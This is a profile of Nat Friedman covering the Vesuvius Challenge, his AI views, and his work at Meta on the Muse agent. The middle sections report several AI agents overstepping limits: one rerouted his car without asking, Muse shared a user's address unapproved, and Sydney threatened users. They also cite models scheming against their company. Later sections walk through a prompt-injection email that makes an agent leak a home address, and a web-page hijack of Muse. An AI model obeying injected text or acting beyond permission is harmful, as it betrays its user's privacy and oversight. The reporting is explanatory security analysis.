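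Friedman and Gross put up the first money, and other donors took the total past $1 million. In an ordinary prize contest, entrants who hope to win keep their discoveries to themselves. To avoid this, the organisers paid smaller progress prizes throughout the year, on condition that the winners published their code or data. Everyone could then start the next stage from the best work so far. The organisers also paid a team to trace the scrolls' layers by hand and gave the results to all the entrants.

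The sharing helped that summer. Casey Handmer, one of the entrants, stared at the flattened scans for hours, noticed a texture like cracked mud in the shape of letters, and told the others. Luke Farritor, a student in Nebraska, trained a model on the few traces of this texture he could find, used it to find more, and trained it again. In October he won $40,000 for finding the first word, *porphyras*, Greek for "purple". Youssef Nader, a student in Berlin, found the same word independently, using models first trained on the fragments.

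The grand prize of $700,000 required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with 85% of the characters legible. Farritor and Nader joined Julian Schilliger, who had won earlier prizes for segmentation software, and submitted 15 columns with more than 2,000 characters. The organisers announced in February 2024 that the team had won. The scroll's author, probably the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus, discusses pleasure and asks whether we enjoy things more when they are scarce.

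That was about 5% of one scroll. For 2024 the organisers asked for 90% of four scrolls, but nobody managed it because tracing the damaged layers still took too much work by hand. In May 2025 the organisers announced the first title read inside a rolled scroll, *On Vices* by Philodemus. Marcel Roth and Micha Nowak won $60,000 for finding it in a scroll that belongs to the Bodleian Library in Oxford.

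Friedman called himself a "carpetbagger" who had arrived after Seales's team had done 99% of the work. The contest mainly sped up the work, and it helped that experts could check whether a result was real Greek. He told Patel that he looks for places where a small effort sets off a large one, and that he doesn't assume someone else must already be doing an obvious thing. He had taken the same approach in 2017, when he co-founded California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. He hoped that one readable scroll would bring in the money to scan the rest and dig out the unexplored parts of the villa.

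### His views on AI in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 Patel asked Friedman, who was very optimistic about AI, to make the case against that optimism. Friedman guessed that GPT-4 had cost about 100 times as much to train as GPT-3, and said it was clearly not 100 times as capable, so further spending might stop being worthwhile. He suggested measuring models by the share of paid jobs they could do on a freelance site such as Upwork, and thought GPT-4 could do very few by itself.

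He told Thompson in June 2024 that AI was in a bubble, "no question", though he thought the excitement was justified. He argued that investors lose money in a bubble but everyone else keeps what they learned. His example was Webvan, a grocery delivery company that failed after the first internet boom. Some of its staff went on to build the warehouse robots that Amazon later bought. He also said AI would certainly be much smarter in five years, even if progress paused on the way.

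He expected many organisations to have powerful models because, he told Patel, the training data was mostly public, the chips were ordinary commercial products, and the important techniques would fit on a couple of sheets of paper and spread quickly. The argument about chips looked weaker within three months, when he and Gross opened Andromeda because start-ups could not get chips. In June 2024 he counted three to five leading companies, far fewer than he had predicted, with none able to keep its prices high.

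Friedman's background in open source made him want people to have these models. The weekend before the Patel interview, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had got Meta's language model LLaMA to run on a laptop by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Friedman was delighted. LLaMA's parameters were circulating online, so it was in practice an open-weight model, one that people can download and run themselves. Friedman thought it was probably better for more people to experiment with models, "at least in their current state".

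He added that his opinion was changing. He was increasingly worried about misuse and something like industrial accidents, though not in the short term, and did not know what to do about them. He saw a small chance of "really bad outcomes". He thought any solution would probably be technical, perhaps some code and a file of instructions for building an AI that does what its makers intend, a goal researchers call alignment. He invested in both alignment work and more capable models because he wasn't convinced the two were opposed.

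He was puzzled that alignment had no open-source community. This was an exaggeration, since researchers had already released tools such as TransformerLens for studying the inside of language models. His proposal also does little about misuse. Instructions help a developer who wants to build a safe system, but someone who downloads a model to do harm can ignore them.

Friedman had got an idea of what an unaligned AI might look like from Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine a month earlier. Sydney had threatened some users. Friedman said the only reason it wasn't frightening was that it "wasn't hooked up to anything". He thought it might have been frightening if it could have posted jobs or used a company's personnel system.

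## Meta Superintelligence Labs and his views on AI, 2025–2026

Friedman began advising Meta in 2024 as one of a small group of outsiders the company consulted on technology, and he joined the company a year later. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, its newest family of open-weight language models, to a lukewarm reception. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, then called Alexandr Wang of Scale AI for advice. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo saying that Meta did not need many people, only very good ones. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team from scratch, and a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI brought Wang to Meta.

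Friedman already knew Wang well. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was a long-time investor in Scale AI and had co-hosted its security conference in Utah in 2023. His and Gross's holdings complicated hiring them. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and turned to hiring the two investors after Sutskever refused. The talks that Kruppa and Mascarenhas reported about buying part of NFDG's fund took place in the same period. A sale would give the fund's backers cash for gains that were mostly on paper, and give Meta a stake in start-ups, including some of its competitors.

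On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff. MSL would include Meta's existing research, model and product teams and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Friedman would lead MSL with him and take charge of AI products and applied research.

In August 2025 Wang split MSL into four groups: TBD Lab, which trains the largest models; FAIR, Meta's older research lab; an infrastructure group; and Products and Applied Research. Wang ran TBD Lab. Friedman headed Products and Applied Research and reported to Wang.

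### What he has worked on at Meta

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, while Friedman was running the product group. In 2026 Meta released a series of language models called Muse, beginning with Muse Spark, and on 8 September it launched a personal AI agent, also called Muse. Witman cites an estimate of 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

These products belong to the area Meta hired Friedman to run, but his contribution to them is unclear. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) credits the underlying models to work under Wang, and Meta's own announcement of the agent does not name Friedman. His current title is also unclear. At the Stripe conference in April 2026, Gross said that he and Friedman both worked at Meta, but the programme listed Friedman only as an investor and entrepreneur.

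Friedman did describe one piece of work there himself. According to Stripe's transcript, he said that Meta's tool for collecting labels (the human judgements and examples used to train models) was cumbersome and required many approvals. New labelling tasks were so hard to start that researchers bundled several questions into one task, ran it less often and learned less. Friedman, who had shown the same impatience with process at GitHub, said that anyone should be able to start such a task without permission, and that changing the staff's tools was among the things "we've done in the first few months".

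### "The slow part of the singularity"

His interviewers at the conference were Patrick Collison, who had joined Meta's board in 2025, and his brother John. Patrick opened by saying it was day 120 of the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself and change becomes too fast to predict. Friedman agreed that it felt that way, but called the present "the slow part" because people at the labs still had to make decisions, run experiments, hold meetings and sleep. He said every lab's main project was to remove people from this process, so that AI systems could do the researchers' work without breaks and on the scale of a data centre.

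He expected several years of "perpetual future shock", with periods of chaos. He said that things might go more slowly than people expected, but that even the most pessimistic people in the field thought in terms of 15 or 20 years, not 200.

Removing people from the work entirely may be harder than giving AI more of it, because someone has to check the results. Later in the conversation, Gross said that checking becomes a bottleneck very quickly and that people need a lot of time to verify code they can't easily test. He was talking about office work such as finance, but a new idea in AI research can also be hard to check, since testing it may require an expensive experiment.

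Friedman thought that AI progress in each field depended mostly on data. "The models are what they eat," he said. He said models had become good at coding first because practice tasks for it are fairly easy to build and the people making AI already know how to program. When John Collison asked why models were still poor at company finance, Friedman said someone could build good training tasks for that too, but it was hard work. He predicted that agents would become good at more such fields within a year. He also expected computer prices to rise and advised the audience to buy the computers they would need next year now.

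### More hacking, then better defences

Friedman's example of the coming chaos was computer security. AI models had recently found decades-old bugs in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, two of the most closely examined open-source projects. This undercut the long-held belief among open-source programmers that heavily used code becomes safe because so many people read it. Friedman did not know whether the reports of these bugs were exaggerated, but he thought the basic change was real. Companies that had occasionally hired experts to attack their software could now have models do it all night, every night, and criminals could use models to attack it just as often.

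Friedman expected things to "get hacked constantly" for a while, because so much vulnerable software was already on the internet. He thought defenders would have the advantage in the long run, since they can test and fix a program before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the release.

That argument is convincing for the case Friedman described, new software from a company with money and a good release process. It is weaker for a hospital running a ten-year-old system that its supplier no longer updates, because the attacker can use the newest model while the hospital may not be able to change the code.

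### The agent that made him drink water

In January 2026 Friedman began using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and devices and keeps running in the background. He connected it to the cameras in his house and gave it his medical test results. The agent concluded that he was dehydrated, and he told it to do "whatever it takes" to make sure he drank water.

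Some time later the agent messaged him that it could see him on the camera, that he should go to the kitchen and drink a bottle of water, and that it would watch to make sure he did. He went, and the agent sent him a picture of himself drinking, with the words "Good job". A few days later, while his Tesla was driving him home, the agent recommended a supplement and told him it had already redirected the car to a shop that sold it.

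John Collison joked that Friedman had built the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. The water agent was far from that, because Friedman had given it the goal, the cameras and permission to be pushy. The car is a better example of the problem, because the agent chose a harmless goal but changed Friedman's route before asking him. He had now connected an agent to his own house and car, although in 2023 he had taken comfort in Sydney's lack of any such connections. He told the story with obvious pleasure but added that other people might not want this.

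He also enjoyed using agents as a hobby. He had bought a skin scanner on eBay that would not run without a missing security key, so he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, study the device and the academic papers about it, then write new software. This cost about $100, and he thought the result was probably better than the original. He concluded that most hardware would become an accessory for its owner's AI. Stripe's transcript attributes this answer to John Collison, but it comes in the middle of Friedman's account of shopping on eBay, and Gross later refers to the device as Friedman's.

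Friedman saw two ways to build an agent for ordinary people. A company can start with something safe and slowly add abilities, or start with something that can do anything and slowly make it safer. He thought the market had chosen the second way, because everyone he knew ran coding agents with the permission requests switched off. He had no figures, and the people he knows are hardly typical. He also said that this was "not safe right now" and that he did not recommend it. He himself would not let an agent read an inbox that strangers could write to.

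### How an email can take over an agent

The reason was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any text the agent fetches as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part comes from and train the model to obey only some of them. But this training only produces a strong tendency, which unusual wording can sometimes override.

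Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The program that runs the agent adds each new message to the model's input. One message is from an attacker, who needed only the user's email address to send it. It looks like an invoice, but a paragraph further down instructs any AI assistant to look up the user's home address and send it to another account. The model chooses its next step based on all the text it has received. If it treats the paragraph as a request, it requests a mailbox search and then an email, and the program carries out both with the user's permissions.

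Friedman said that even the best models were still "trivially" open to this, and that he could take over an agent or a car with one well-written message. Meta had published advice on the same problem six months earlier. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which also uses an email assistant as its example, lists three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data, and changing things or sending information out. It says an agent should have at most two of them at a time unless someone or something supervises it. Friedman's precaution removes the first ability. If a Muse user connects an email account and lets the agent send messages, the agent has all three, so it needs supervision under Meta's rule.

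### Muse's defences

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed Muse assuming that an attacker may already control the agent. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. The agent works in a sealed-off part of it. Meta stores passwords outside that part, so the agent can log in to a website without seeing the password. Other models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

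Everything Muse sends to the internet also passes through a second agent, Sentinel, which can allow it, block it or refer it to the user. In the email example, Sentinel would still have a chance to stop the outgoing message if the hidden paragraph had fooled Muse. Meta (2026) adds that users decide whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it, that Muse requests approval before sending an email or buying something, and that it keeps a full record of its actions. For purchases, it uses Stripe's Link service, which creates a single-use card number. Friedman had told Stripe in April that agents would spend money and need new systems for identity, pricing and disputes.

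Asking the user for approval helps only if the user reads the request, and someone who gets many requests may start to approve them by reflex. Sheasha also writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and that giving early versions access to employees' inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for other flaws.

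### What outsiders found

Within three weeks of the launch, a user complained that Muse had agreed to a very low price with a Facebook Marketplace buyer and sent the buyer to his building. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). This looks like a mistake rather than an attack, but if the user's account is right, Muse gave a stranger private information without the check Meta had promised for sensitive actions.

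The security company NebuSec published a more serious result on 20 November. In a laboratory test, it took over Muse with a single prepared web page by exploiting several flaws in sequence. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the user's chats and stored memories were sent to an outside server without a request for approval, and that the researchers could alter both. They eventually reached the store of users' logins. Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) reports the same finding. NebuSec said that no real users were affected and that Meta had fixed the flaws before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this two days later.

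The test supports Friedman's warning that agents were "quite unsafe", even for a product his own employer had designed with that danger in mind. Meta had said that Sentinel would check all outgoing traffic and that a hijacked agent could do only limited damage, but both claims proved wrong. The test does not show that hijacking Muse is easy, since NebuSec needed the skill to find a chain of flaws. The attack also used a web page, not an email. An ordinary user still has good reason to keep the inbox disconnected, as Friedman does, or at least to let Muse read mail but not send it.

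### Meta's case for giving everyone superintelligence

Meta's position on open-weight models has changed twice since 2024. That year Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", but he also said on a podcast that releasing models might become unsafe if their capabilities changed enough (Fortune, 2025). TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* notes that Meta seemed to abandon open models for closed ones early in 2026.

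In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would release some again, and explained why in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control superintelligence. He argues that no single system could be good to everyone, because people want conflicting things. He would therefore give superintelligence to everybody and let them check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court without deserving to, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

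He applies the same reasoning to hacking. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses. Like Friedman, he expects defenders to have the advantage, and he adds that they will have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, better models. He argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI centralises power and keeps useful tools from the people who secure small systems.

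The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's, but having the same model as an attacker does not protect a person from a biological weapon. Zuckerberg is less sure here. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, but he accepts that there are few precedents.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg has turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. It points to OpenAI models that had schemed against the company for months. Zuckerberg does list keeping control of superintelligence among his concerns, and Meta tests for loss of control. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model's use in the Meta AI assistant. But Platformer's objection still applies to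 the essay's main argument, because handing out more agents gives people a balance of power only if each agent does what its owner wants. In NebuSec's test, Muse worked for someone other than its owner.

TechTarget doubted that Meta would keep its promises, but Meta soon kept one about open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, immediately, and that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on Apple desktop computers. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training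 and said it met the company's internal risk limits. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons. Meta's decision to restrict its most capable system, at least for now, is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning about restrictions.

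We can't tell from any of this what Friedman thinks. At the Stripe conference, Patrick Collison offered his guests a choice of three topics, one of them open models, and Gross chose to talk about whether data centres should be beautiful. Friedman added that AI was making people ask what kind of life they wanted and what they valued, which he thought was "really good". In 2023 he supported open-weight models, but only those of that time, and models have become far more capable since.
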